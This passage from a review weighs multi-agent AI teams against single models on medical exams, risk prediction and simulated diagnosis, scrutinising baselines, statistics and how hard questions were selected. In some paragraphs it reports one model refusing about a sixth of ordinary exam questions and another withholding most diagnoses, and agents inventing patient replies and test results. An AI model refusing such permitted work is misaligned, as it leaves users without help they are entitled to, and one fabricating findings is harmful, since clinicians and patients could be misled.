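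The team also used two models, Qwen-VL-Max to process the images and DeepSeek-V3 to contribute to the discussion, while the single model had no such addition. Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a strong text model to a vision model. On the pathology questions, MedAgents led CoT-SC by only 1.4 points.

Neither approach came near M³AE, a much smaller model trained on questions of this type, which scored 89.1% on the radiology questions and 90.7% on the pathology questions. On 179 radiology questions that needed a short written answer, M³AE scored 72.0%, while the single general model answering directly scored 46.4%, slightly above all four teams. For questions about X-rays, using the specialized model would therefore help far more than organizing general models into a team. General models did better on text questions, where older specialized models scored 32% to 37% on MedQA.

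### Predicting deaths and readmissions

For the third task, each method read a patient's measurements and estimated the risk that the patient would die in hospital or return within 30 days. The main measure is called AUROC. For deaths, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing gives 50%. Zhu and colleagues used 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and 200 COVID-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan:

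| Method | Deaths, Boston | Readmissions, Boston | Deaths, Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 76.9 | 62.7 | 89.7 |
| MedAgents | 81.5 | 67.6 | 88.2 |
| ReConcile | 77.8 | 68.9 | 93.6 |
| ColaCare | 82.9 | 68.9 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 86.0 | 62.7 | 95.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 84.0 | 73.9 | 85.6 |
| AdaCare, trained on records | 94.3 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

The teams beat DeepSeek-V3 alone in seven of nine comparisons. ColaCare gained 6 points in predicting deaths among 200 patients in Boston, but only 17 of them died. Moving one of those 17 from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top would raise the score by 5.9 points.

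A second measure, AUPRC, reflects the share of patients flagged as high-risk who died, averaged over a range of cut-offs for flagging. It matters more to a ward that has to act on the warnings. ColaCare scored 34.7% on it and DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 33.5%, so the improvement nearly disappears. AdaCare scored 81.9%.

This test also had no vote by the single model, which made one estimate per patient while the teams combined several opinions. Averaging five estimates from the single model would have been a natural baseline and taken little compute. It might well help, because a model that gives many patients the same round number, such as 0.3, can't rank them against one another, and averaging breaks some of those ties.

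In all three columns, replacing the base model improved the result more than any team did. GPT-4o alone predicted deaths better than every team did, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did the same for readmissions.

The original ColaCare got its predictions from models trained on patient records and used agents to add to them. Wang and colleagues reported relative improvements in AUPRC of 0.9% to 4.5% across four prediction tasks. So even as designed, ColaCare got most of its accuracy from the trained models, and the agents' discussion added a little accuracy and a report that doctors can read.

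### Lay summaries and data analysis

For lay summaries, Zhu and colleagues adapted the AgentSimp framework, in which seven agents handled each text in turn. One set the guidelines, another picked out the key information, and a third wrote a draft. The others checked the draft, added metaphors, explained medical terms and proofread the result. The single model received either a basic prompt or a detailed one, with or without two examples.

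Five collections of 100 texts each, scored in two ways, give ten comparisons. The seven agents beat a single call with the basic prompt in five of them, and beat a single call with the detailed prompt and examples in one. The six extra calls therefore produced no visible benefit. However, both scores measure how closely the wording follows a human summary, which favours models trained on such summaries and may undervalue a good metaphor.

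Agents helped most with data analysis. Zhu and colleagues had a model generate questions about the two hospital datasets, then selected 100 of them by hand. Some require a simple count of patients, while others require a predictive model, a chart or a full report. The researchers compared a single model, DeepSeek-V3, which had one attempt at writing a program, with SmolAgents, OpenManus and Owl, three general agent frameworks running on the same model. Three doctoral students in computer science graded the results.

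The paper lists the grade for every task, so the totals are easy to work out. Counting a clearly presented report as correct, they are:

| Method | Correct, of 100 | Nothing produced, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 27 | 34 |
| SmolAgents | 40 | 11 |
| OpenManus | 40 | 16 |
| Owl | 20 | 52 |

The list also allows a paired test. SmolAgents completed 22 tasks that the single model failed, and failed 9 that the single model completed. Its 13-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenManus has the same lead with a slightly smaller margin of error. The single model got 19 of the 25 simple data extraction tasks right, SmolAgents 20 and OpenManus 18, so the agents' leads came almost entirely from modelling and reports.

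But the agents had tools that the single model lacked. They could open the data file, run Python code, read the error message and try again. The single model saw only the column names and had to write a working program without running it. A single agent with the same tools would be a fairer comparison, but MedAgentBoard doesn't include one. Owl's result shows that tools alone don't guarantee success.

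Part of the single model's deficit also looks easy to fix. In 10 of the 25 modelling tasks, the graders' complaint was that its program had not saved the trained model. No agent framework received that complaint. The instruction in the single model's prompt was to save "the running results", and a more explicit one might have recovered some of those tasks.

### A Chilean licensing exam

The retest that favours agents most comes from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. Altermatt, Neyem and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of single-agent and multi-agent language models in Spanish language medical competency*, used 1,062 practice questions for EUNACOM, the exam that doctors must pass to practise in Chile. The journal *BMC Medical Education* published the study in May 2025. The base model was GPT-4o, and each method answered all the questions six times, twice at each of three temperature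 settings, with the answer options in random order. Unlike MedAgentBoard, the study reports calls and time for every method:

| Method | Correct (%) | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.90 | 1 | 1.5 |
| CoT | 86.86 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Few-shot | 86.88 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Medprompt | 86.96 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Few-shot CoT | 87.67 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Self-reflection | 85.38 | 2.65 | 4.2 |
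| Vote of six agents | 87.22 | 6 | 12.5 |
| MedAgents | 87.99 | 17 | 64 |
| MDAgents | 89.97 | 21.14 | 192 |

MDAgents leads few-shot CoT by 2.3 points, or about 24 questions. Altermatt and colleagues report that its lead over all other methods is statistically significant, but their test appears to compare the scores of whole runs. If so, the test shows that MDAgents consistently does better on these questions, but not that it would do better on others. If the two methods' scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on their difference is about 2.7 points, slightly more than the lead.

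MDAgents' advantage here is probably real. In an average run, it missed about 107 questions and few-shot CoT missed about 131. A paired test would distinguish this difference from chance if the two methods missed at least 44 of the same questions. An overlap that large is very likely, because both methods used GPT-4o and so had the same gaps in knowledge.

MedAgents, with 17 calls, got about three more questions right per run than few-shot CoT did with one. The simple vote of six agents scored slightly lower than few-shot CoT, and two versions that weighted or ranked the votes scored about half a point below the simple vote. Self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, scored lower than answering without a review.

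The baselines have weaknesses, however. Medprompt normally takes a vote over five calls, but the version that Altermatt and colleagues ran made only one, so it apparently left out the vote. Few-shot CoT took only 0.2 seconds longer than a direct answer, which leaves time for very little written reasoning. The study also has no CoT-SC baseline that makes close to MDAgents' 21 calls.

### Why the two retests disagree

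The disagreement is easier to understand if each method is measured from the zero-shot score in the same study, in percentage points:

| Method | MedQA, DeepSeek-V3 | Chilean exam, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| CoT | +9.8 | +1.0 |
| Vote | +12.4 (CoT-SC) | +1.3 (six agents) |
| MedAgents | +7.8 | +2.1 |
| MDAgents | +1.3 | +4.1 |

Every method in the table beat a direct answer in both studies. The results differ most in how much written reasoning helped. It added almost 10 points to DeepSeek-V3's score on MedQA but only one point to GPT-4o's score on the Chilean exam. When one chain of thought captures most of the available gain, a team can add little. Reasoning may have helped GPT-4o so little because the Chilean exam mostly tests recall, or because the model's reasoning was too brief. If it was too brief, MDAgents may have won partly because only its agents reasoned through the questions fully.

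The studies also used different versions of MDAgents. The version in the Chilean study made 21 calls per question, more than twice the 9.3 that Kim and colleagues had counted for their three-agent version. Altermatt and colleagues thus used more agents than the original, or agents that exchanged more messages. The version in MedAgentBoard seems to have worked badly.

Even if the 2.3-point gain is real, it may not justify the extra calls and time for a user. MDAgents needed about 20 more calls per question than few-shot CoT, or almost 900 extra calls for each additional correct answer, and it took more than three minutes per question instead of two seconds. Altermatt and colleagues suggest keeping teams for cases that are ambiguous or involve several specialties, since simple prompts already answer most of the exam correctly. That would require reliably recognizing those cases in advance,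 which the grading step in MDAgents is meant to do. In their test, that step still led to an average of 21 calls per question, although a single direct answer was right 86% of the time.

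## Reasoning models and the hardest exam questions, 2025 to 2026

MedQA now leaves a team even less room for improvement than the Chilean exam did. A reasoning model, trained to reason at length before answering, answers about 96% of MedQA questions correctly in a single call.

### Why MedQA stopped separating methods

Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests language models, ranks OpenAI's o1 first, with 96.5%. GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro follow less than 0.2 points behind. Vals AI used 2,000 MedQA questions, so the top twelve models are within the margin of error of o1. No later model on the list has scored higher than o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

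In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) got similar scores on the standard test set without giving the models solved examples or telling them to reason. GPT-5 scored 96.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 79.7% because it refused to answer 222 of the 1,273 questions. It got 96.6% of the others right. The refusals had little to do with difficulty, since the three other models in the study all answered most of the questions that Fable 5 missed.

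A model that scores 96% misses about 51 of the 1,273 questions. At that level, the unpaired margin of error for the difference between two methods is 1.5 points. A team would have to correct about 20 of the 51 misses, without changing any correct answer to a wrong one, before its total score alone could show that it had helped.

*From Small to Large* (2026) concludes that only MedQA, the licensing exam benchmark, is saturated. Its best MedQA score is 94.7%, and even a model with 9 billion parameters beat GPT-4's 2023 result. On PubMedQA, its best score is 81.6%, barely above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023. With so little change in three years, PubMedQA does not separate methods either. In Okonkwo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 71.7% on 1,000 PubMedQA questions, well below GPT-4's result. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the disputed labels are probably to blame.

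Models have more room to improve on MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 specialist-level questions with ten options each. GPT-5 scored 54.6% on it, and Fable 5 scored 66.1%, excluding the questions it refused.

### A test made of failed questions

Another way to find room for improvement is to collect the questions that models get wrong, as Tang, Shao and colleagues did in *MEDAGENTSBENCH* (March 2025). The journal *Patterns* published the final version, *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, in July 2026.

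The group had ten base models answer the questions in eight medical datasets. It treated a question as hard if fewer than half of the models got it right, and selected 862 of these. They form nine subsets because MedXpertQA contributes two, one testing reasoning and the other understanding. Most subsets have 100 questions. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on the whole MedQA test set but 32.2% on the 100 hard MedQA questions.

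Four of the group's thirteen members had worked on MedAgents. Two others, who ran the baseline experiments, had helped design AFlow and SPO, which the benchmark also tests. AFlow automatically searches for a good arrangement of model calls, and SPO repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to feedback. MDAgents came from a different group, so its results here are more independent.

The two versions of the paper reach different conclusions. The first version presented reasoning models and agents mainly as competing approaches. Reasoning models did best on hard questions, and AFlow came closest among the other methods. The final version calls the two approaches complementary and reports that agents raise accuracy further when the base model is a reasoning model.

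Part of the change comes from new experiments. The first version's main comparison of methods used GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The final version adds two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, and runs every method three times.

The older teams also scored higher in the final version than in the first, with GPT-4o as the base model in both. MedAgents rose from 20.0% to 25.9% and MDAgents from 16.1% to 24.2%. Most of each increase came from the three subsets with up to ten answer options. On one of these, taken from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), both teams rose from 8% to almost 40%. The earlier scores look like the result of a fault in how the program handled long lists of options, so the first version probably underrated both teams.

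### The case for agents on a reasoning model

In the final paper, o3-mini scores 27.8% on the hard questions with a plain prompt, 32.7% with chain of thought, 34.1% with Multi-Persona and 35.1% with MDAgents. This is the strongest recent evidence for agents because the base model is a reasoning model, the questions leave plenty of room for improvement, and MDAgents' designers did not run the test.

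The paper's full results include more methods and base models. The scores below are averages of the nine subsets (percent correct), and they differ by a few tenths from the figures in the paper's text:

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.9 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 28.0 |
| CoT | 19.7 | 26.2 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| CoT-SC | 19.4 | 25.9 | 26.3 | 32.3 |
| Medprompt | 18.1 | 24.3 | 26.7 | 33.6 |
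| Self-Refine | 20.8 | 27.3 | 29.2 | 32.7 |
| Multi-Persona | 20.0 | 27.9 | 29.4 | 34.5 |
| MedAgents | 18.3 | 25.9 | 26.8 | 32.4 |
| MDAgents | 17.2 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 35.2 |
| SPO | 20.1 | 27.7 | – | – |
| AFlow | 20.1 | 29.8 | – | – |

Every method beats the zero-shot score with every base model, often by a wide margin. Such uniform gains are suspicious because several of these methods had added little or nothing on ordinary exams.

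### What happens on a second attempt

The zero-shot scores may be low simply because the group picked questions that the models had failed. Suppose three models answer 1,000 questions, and each model has an even chance of getting any question right. All three will fail on about 125 questions, and exactly one will succeed on about 375. If a researcher keeps only the questions that fewer than half of the models got right, about 500 remain. Each model answered about 125 of those correctly, so each scores about 25%.

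If the same models answer the same 500 questions again, each still has an even chance on every question and so scores about 50%. The score has doubled although neither the models nor the prompts have changed. With ten models and a limit of four correct answers per question, as in MedicalAgentsBench, the same calculation gives a rise from 34% to 50%.

The size of this effect depends on how much luck affected the first answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question would get the same score the second time. But a new prompt also changes some answers, and on questions that a model has mostly failed, those changes can correct more answers than they can spoil.

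The rate for random guessing gives a sense of how severe the selection was. Four of the subsets have four options per question, PubMedQA has three, MedBullets has five and the two from MedXpertQA have ten. The MMLU-Pro questions have between three and ten, and counting them all as ten gives the lowest possible rate:

(4 × 25% + 33.3% + 20% + 3 × 10%) / 9 = 20.4%

GPT-4o mini's zero-shot score of 11.0% is roughly half what random guessing would get. The final paper reports that SPO "nearly doubles performance" by raising the score to 20.1%, which is about the same as guessing. All nine methods scored between 17.2% and 20.8% with this model, so on average none clearly beat guessing.

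The average hides some skill. With chain of thought, GPT-4o mini scored 35.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions, far above chance, but scores far below chance elsewhere pulled the average down. A model can score below chance if a wrong option is tempting or the answer key is wrong. In either case, 11% is a poor estimate of how GPT-4o mini would do on a new attempt.

### Was the baseline run also the selection run?

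The zero-shot baseline very probably came from the same runs that screened the questions. Tang, Shao and colleagues refer readers to their table of model scores for the screening runs. That table also gives each model's zero-shot score on the hard set, and the same figures appear as the zero-shot baseline in their comparison of methods.

The final version describes its zero-shot scores as averages of three runs, but all 90 of its hard-set scores, for ten models and nine subsets, are within 0.3 points of those in the first version. Three new runs would have changed some scores by more than that, and most would have risen because the questions were selected using the models' earlier answers. Many of the scores, such as GPT-4o's 32.2% on the hard MedQA questions, also can't be averages of three runs on 100 questions, which would have to end in .0, .3 or .7. The baseline therefore still appears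 to be based on the same answers used to select the questions.

The first version of the paper also included results for few-shot prompting without written reasoning, which the final version drops. GPT-4o mini went from 10.8% zero-shot to 21.6% with solved examples, its best score with any method, including every team. Solved examples had raised GPT-4's MedQA score by only 2.5 points in 2023, so a second attempt at selected questions more likely explains much of the gain here. With GPT-4o, few-shot prompting added only 2.7 points.

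The gain from chain of thought with o3-mini is also odd, because a reasoning model reasons whether or not the prompt tells it to, so the instruction should make little difference. More than half of the 5-point gain comes from the MMLU-Pro questions, where o3-mini's score rose from 15.0% to 40.3%. Selection could explain part of that rise, and a difference in how the program read answers to questions with many options could explain the rest. Either way, o3-mini's score with chain of thought is probably a better estimate of the bare model's ability than the 27.8% it scored without it.

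### MDAgents against a vote

Comparing the methods with one another is fairer, because none of their results were used to select the questions. With o3-mini, MDAgents scored 35.2%, CoT (a single call with chain of thought) 33.0% and CoT-SC (a vote over several such calls) 32.3%. MDAgents leads the bare model by 7 points, but it leads CoT by only 2.2 points and CoT-SC by 2.9.

A lead of 2.9 points is about 25 questions out of 862, which is within the unpaired margin of error of about 4.5 points. But MDAgents beat the vote on eight of the nine subsets. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would win at least eight only about 4% of the time. The 4% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since MDAgents stands out only because it came first of seven methods. A small real advantage is still plausible.

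Voting is also at a disadvantage on the hard set, because the group had kept questions that most models got wrong. As with the voter who is right only 30% of the time, a majority vote then does worse than a single sample. CoT-SC scored 0.3 to 1.9 points below plain CoT with all four base models, whereas in MedAgentBoard it scored higher than plain CoT on MedQA. CoT-SC is therefore easier to beat on questions chosen this way than on a normal exam.

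The strongest evidence against MDAgents is its performance with the other base models. It came last of all the methods with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o1-mini. The final paper argues that frameworks like MDAgents are most useful on top of a reasoning model, but o1-mini is also a reasoning model, and with it MDAgents scored 2.2 points below a single call with chain of thought. The best score in the paper thus depends on one pairing of framework and model.

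Even that score may be slightly too high. MDAgents' results with o3-mini include averages of 58.5%, 20.4% and 29.9% on subsets of 100 questions, which three complete runs can't produce. Some answers may be missing from the count, which would inflate the score if the researchers left out questions on which the team gave no readable answer instead of marking them wrong.

Multi-Persona has a smaller but steadier lead. It beat CoT-SC with all four base models, by 0.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 2.2 points. Three agents, playing a medical student, a professor and a researcher, answer the question, read one another's reasoning and answer again, and a final step combines their views. Smit and colleagues tested a different method under the same name, a debate between an angel and a devil. Self-Refine, which uses a single model, did about as well as Multi-Persona with three of the base models and 1.8 points worse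 with o3-mini. Much of Multi-Persona's advantage over CoT-SC's voting may therefore come from reviewing a first answer, which a single model can also do.

This exchange helped in one of the group's worked examples and hurt in another. In the first, a patient in septic shock needs another drug to raise his blood pressure. A single chain of thought led to hydrocortisone, a steroid. The agents disagreed at first, compared their reasons and settled on epinephrine, the correct answer.

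In the other case, a five-year-old girl has a bone infection a week after a cat bite. The right treatment is ampicillin with sulbactam, which covers the bacteria that cats usually carry. The professor agent chose it at first, while the student and researcher agents chose vancomycin, which targets a resistant strain of staphylococcus. After reading their arguments, the professor switched to vancomycin, and the team gave the wrong answer. A vote would also have selected vancomycin, two to one, but it would have recorded the disagreement.

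### Checks by medical students, and wrong answer keys

The final paper acknowledges that its 50% threshold "introduces a potential circularity", because the threshold defines difficulty by the failures of the models under test. The group offers the variety of models in the pool and an independent human check as safeguards, but neither addresses the problem of second attempts. The group could have measured that problem by running the plain prompt again on the chosen questions, or by testing models that had played no part in choosing them.

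For the human check, four medical students rated how many steps of reasoning each of 180 questions takes, on a scale from one to five. Ten questions came from each full dataset and ten from each hard subset. The hard questions more often needed four or five steps, so the screen did not simply pick questions about obscure facts. The students' agreement coefficient was 0.62, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.11 for MedBullets.

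The number of steps is also a loose measure of a question's difficulty. One of the paper's examples describes a man who delivers packages and has a fever, chest pain and a widened shadow near the heart on his X-ray. All four students counted three steps in it. The printed explanation gives the right option, a capsule made of D-glutamate, but attributes it to the common pneumonia bacterium. The anthrax bacterium has that capsule, and anthrax also fits the patient's job and X-ray.

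The students helped more by catching bad questions. The group removed 21, of which five had a wrong answer in the key, five lacked information needed to answer and eleven had no clinical relevance. In one question, about which nerve is associated with chewing, the answer was listed as the ninth cranial nerve when it is the fifth. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so selecting questions that models fail also selects faulty ones. If 2% of MedQA's keys were wrong, the full test would have about 25 such questions, which would be barely noticeable. Most of them would pass the screen, though, and become candidates for a set of only 100 questions.

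Some faulty questions probably remain. On two subsets that together make up almost a quarter of the benchmark, none of the four base models matched random guessing with any method. The best score was 31.3% on the PubMedQA subset, where guessing would get 33.3%, and 23.0% on MedExQA, a set of questions from specialties such as audiology and physical therapy, where guessing would get 25%. Tempting wrong options could produce scores like these, but so could wrong or debatable answer keys, so a method that does better on such questions may not be better at medicine. SPO's whole lead over chain of thought, with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, comes from PubMedQA.

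### A better model or a team?

The cost result is better supported than the result for agents. The agent methods scored between 25% and 30% with GPT-4o, while o3-mini alone scored 27.8% at a tenth of the cost or less. Part of the saving comes from lower token prices. Vals AI lists o3-mini at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. The rest comes from making one call instead of many. These figures exclude the cost of training o3-mini, which OpenAI has not published.

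Question selection probably lowered o3-mini's plain score but not the scores of the GPT-4o teams, so this comparison probably understates how well o3-mini did against them. With a chain-of-thought prompt, o3-mini scored 33.0% in one call, higher than GPT-4o with any method. It also beat the general-purpose agents in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, which reached 30.3% on this benchmark with web browsers and code tools.

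The final paper recommends using a reasoning model if readers can afford one, and adding agents for further accuracy. Its data support the first recommendation much more strongly than the second. All the base models date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since improved scores far more than any team in the study did. On the full MedXpertQA, o3-mini scored 34.0% on the reasoning questions and 31.8% on the others. GPT-5 scored 54.6% on the same dataset from a single direct prompt, more than 20 points higher. On the hard MedXpertQA questions, MDAgents improved on o3-mini's majority vote by 1.6 and 1.2 points.

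## Diagnosis from cases, consultations and records, 2025 to 2026

Defenders of agent teams can argue that exam questions are the wrong test. A MedQA question gives all the findings in one paragraph and lists the possible answers, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and has no list of diagnoses to choose from. A real case has more work to divide among agents and more that a single model could overlook. Zhu and colleagues did find in MedAgentBoard that agents helped most with analysing clinical data, but those agents could run code and the single model could not.

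Several research groups have since tested teams of AI agents on case reports, simulated consultations and hospital records. Some found large gains, but the teams often had tools, documents or patient data that the single model lacked.

### Rare diseases

*Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025) describes Multi-Agent Conversation (MAC), a framework that imitates a hospital meeting where doctors from several disciplines discuss a patient. The doctor agents talk over several rounds and try to reach agreement, with a supervisor agent taking part.

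*A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis* (Spieser, Balapour and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of MAC, a team of AI agents, on 302 rare-disease cases. The team's most likely diagnosis was correct in 34.11% of cases, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone. The difference is about 44 cases, or twice the unpaired margin of error, so a lucky choice of cases doesn't explain it. Neither does a stronger model, because the agents also ran on GPT-4. MAC adds conversation between the agents but no search engine or database.

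MAC does use more computation on each case, though, so the two percentages can't separate the effect of discussion from that of the extra computation. A model often misses a rare disease because it never lists it as a candidate. Several agents that each propose candidates are more likely to name the disease, but so are several independent answers from one GPT-4. Self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, is awkward here because two answers may use different names for the same disease, and a disease named in only one answer out of five will lose the vote. A closer single-model comparison for MAC would be something like ensemble refinement, in which the model takes its own earlier answers as input and then chooses.

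Other diagnosis studies report gains, in one case much larger than MAC's, but they are weaker evidence for teamwork. *The Application Landscape Analysis of Multi-agent Collaboration Research in the Medical Field*, a 2026 review by Zhu, Li and colleagues (a different group from MedAgentBoard's), lists four of them alongside MAC. DeepGut, a system for digestive diseases, raised diagnostic accuracy from 52.9% to 97.8%, but the test had only 20 patients and the baseline tool handled a single type of data. In a system for Alzheimer's disease, nine agents each read a different type of data, such as a brain scan or a memory test, and five senior agents combined and criticized their findings. The team scored 88% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The best of the nine agents scored 78% alone, but it had only one of the nine types of data.

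### Simulated consultations

*AgentClinic* comes closer to a doctor's work by simulating a clinic in which language models play all the parts. The doctor agent, the only one being tested, starts with little more than a complaint, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. It questions a patient agent, which is given the symptoms and history but not the diagnosis, and requests test results from a measurement agent.

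In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (February 2026), Liu, Carrero and colleagues gave the doctor up to 20 turns to name a disease. They compared Meta's Llama-4, working alone and without tools, with OpenManus, one of the general agent frameworks from MedAgentBoard, running on the same Llama-4. OpenManus alternates between reasoning and using tools, including a web browser and a program for running code, and does not use a panel of doctors.

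The cases came from 214 MedQA questions, rewritten as patients, and from 200 hospital records:

| System | MedQA patients, % correct | Tokens | Seconds | Hospital patients, % correct | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4 | 14,576 | 32 | 21.0 | 14,885 | 25 |
| OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1 | 92,954 | 39 | 24.0 | 102,604 | 42 |
| OpenManus, medical prompt | 56.5 | 142,316 | 55 | 28.0 | 184,227 | 102 |
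| OpenManus, medical prompt and more tool use | 60.3 | 168,957 | 69 | 27.5 | 217,425 | 93 |

The best version diagnosed 19 more of the MedQA patients than Llama-4 alone, using almost 12 times the tokens and twice the time. Liu and colleagues did not find this gain statistically significant, even with a paired test. The gain on the hospital patients is also uncertain, because the paper gives Llama-4's score on them as 21.0% in one place and 24.0% in another.

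Prompting may account for much of OpenManus's lead over Llama-4 alone. Without changes, OpenManus did slightly worse on the MedQA patients. It moved ahead after the researchers told it to act as a physician's assistant and added worked examples meant to stop it from inventing facts. Llama-4 alone ran zero-shot and without the role instruction, so the results don't show how it would have done with the same prompting.

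The simulation also has a weakness as a test, because a model can score low if it withholds a diagnosis as well as if it lacks skill. GPT-4.1 did well on written questions but diagnosed only 1.4% of the MedQA patients correctly. On another set of cases, with medical images, it gave no diagnosis for more than 93% of patients, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its safety restrictions.

Liu and colleagues also used the 862 exam questions in MedAgentsBench (later renamed MedicalAgentsBench), which most models had failed. OpenManus scored 30.3% and Llama-4 alone scored 23.2%, a statistically significant difference. Written reasoning may explain some of the gap. Llama-4 used an average of 276 tokens per question, including the question itself, so it probably wrote little reasoning, while OpenManus used 29,150. Chain of thought alone had raised GPT-4o's score on this set by 8 points, though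 part of that rise came from the way the set was built. OpenManus's web browser may also have helped, because a search may turn up a published exam question with its answer. GPT-4.1, with no tools and 274 tokens per question, scored 28.8%, which is not significantly lower than OpenManus's score. Manus, a commercial system in which separate parts plan, act and check, scored only 16.1%.

The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects, allow even less comparison. On its 222 text questions in biology and medicine, OpenManus scored 8.6% and Llama-4 scored 5.0%, a difference of eight questions. OpenManus used an average of 14,837 tokens and took 11.3 seconds, compared with 1,061 tokens and 7.0 seconds for Llama-4. Llama-4 and GPT-4.1 both came out in April 2025, so these low scores don't show what current models can do.

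The researchers then read the agents' reasoning and counted two kinds of hallucination: replies the patient had never given and results of tests the agent had never requested. Unmodified OpenManus produced 728 of them in the 214 MedQA consultations, and 97% of consultations had at least one. A filter caught most, but 196 got through and affected the diagnosis in 149 consultations. In the version with the medical prompt and more tool use, the total fell to 461, and hallucinations affected the diagnosis in 77 consultations, still more than a third.

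Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations. That figure compares the hallucinations that remained in the improved version with all those the unmodified version produced. Within the improved version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations (83%) across both sets of patients. Liu and colleagues did not do the same count for Llama-4 alone, so their results don't show whether an agent system hallucinates more than a single model. Diagnoses were not significantly less accurate in the consultations where hallucinations got through. Liu and colleagues suggest that an invented finding may have led the agent to gather more information.

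### Splitting one diagnosis among three agents

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) compared teams and single agents that had access to the same information. It used the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel). Each system started with the patient's history and could request physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans. A separate model looked up the requested results and returned nothing else.

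Bedi and colleagues tested eight single agents, each with a different base model, and 26 teams. A single agent handled the whole case. In a team, one agent requested the information, another labelled each laboratory value as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses. The agents passed their work from one to the next without discussing it.

One of these teams, "Best of Breed", used the model that did each job best on 1,190 of the patients: GPT-4o to gather information, GPT-4.1 to interpret the laboratory values and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis. On another 1,190 patients, it diagnosed 67.65% correctly, compared with 75.63% for the best single agent and 77.39% for the best team. Both differences from Best of Breed are far too large to be due to chance.

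The best team used almost the same models as Best of Breed in reversed roles, with Gemini 2.0 Flash gathering and interpreting the information and GPT-4o making the diagnosis. Best of Breed failed at the handover to the diagnosing agent. GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential test, particularly a scan for patients with pancreatitis. A single agent can still order the scan at that point, but the team's diagnosing agent could not. In 165 cases, Gemini tried to order tests anyway and then made up the results. The best team made up results in 5 cases.

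Bedi and colleagues call this an optimization paradox, because combining the best components did not produce the best system. The paradox comes partly from how they defined "best". They picked the information gatherer mainly by how many of the recommended categories of test it covered per test ordered, which favors agents that stop early. Across the 34 systems, this measure was almost uncorrelated with diagnostic accuracy. A hospital that chose the gatherer by how well the whole team diagnosed patients might have avoided this problem.

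Teams and single agents were close to tied in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The best team diagnosed 21 more patients correctly than the best single agent, a lead of 1.8 percentage points with an unpaired margin of error of 3.4 points. The comparison also favors teams because it uses the best of 26 teams but the best of only eight single agents. If errors were independent, that difference alone would add about 0.7 points to the lead. When every team was compared with every single agent, the team was more accurate in 52.9% of the pairings. Neither the teams nor the single agents included a vote over repeated answers.

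Teams did label laboratory values better, and they cost less to run in 77% of the pairings. The lower cost is unusual, and it shows that a team that divides up the work can cost less than one in which every agent repeats it.

Mixing models did not help. Teams with three different base models had a median accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 74.3% for single-model teams, after the researchers excluded one single-model team that scored 54%. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was in the opposite direction from ReConcile, where researchers hoped that different models would correct one another. Bedi and colleagues suspect that models from different companies format and read information differently, so some of it is lost when one model passes it to another.

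These agents only passed results forward. *Inter-Agent Information Sharing in Multi-Agent Medical Diagnosis* (Shao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a controlled test to see whether diagnostic agents do better when they share information. Sharing changed some intermediate results and the number of tokens used, but the study found no statistically supported gain in the final diagnosis.

### When the team includes weaker models

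*Occam’s Razor in AI-assisted complex diagnosis* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with two teams of models on 915 complex cases from 28 specialties. The five models can run on a clinic's own server, which a clinic with a poor internet connection may need. One team voted, and the other, called the adaptive system, routed cases among models and weighted their answers. Everything ran offline, so the teams could not search the web.

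The best single model was GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its first diagnosis was correct in 51.6% of cases, compared with 46.9% for the adaptive team, a difference of 43 cases. On a ten-point scale for how well the answers covered the correct diagnosis, GPT-oss-20b averaged 4.68 and the adaptive team 4.13. The adaptive team also scored lower on safety. GPT-oss-20b took 30 seconds per case, while the voting team took 200.

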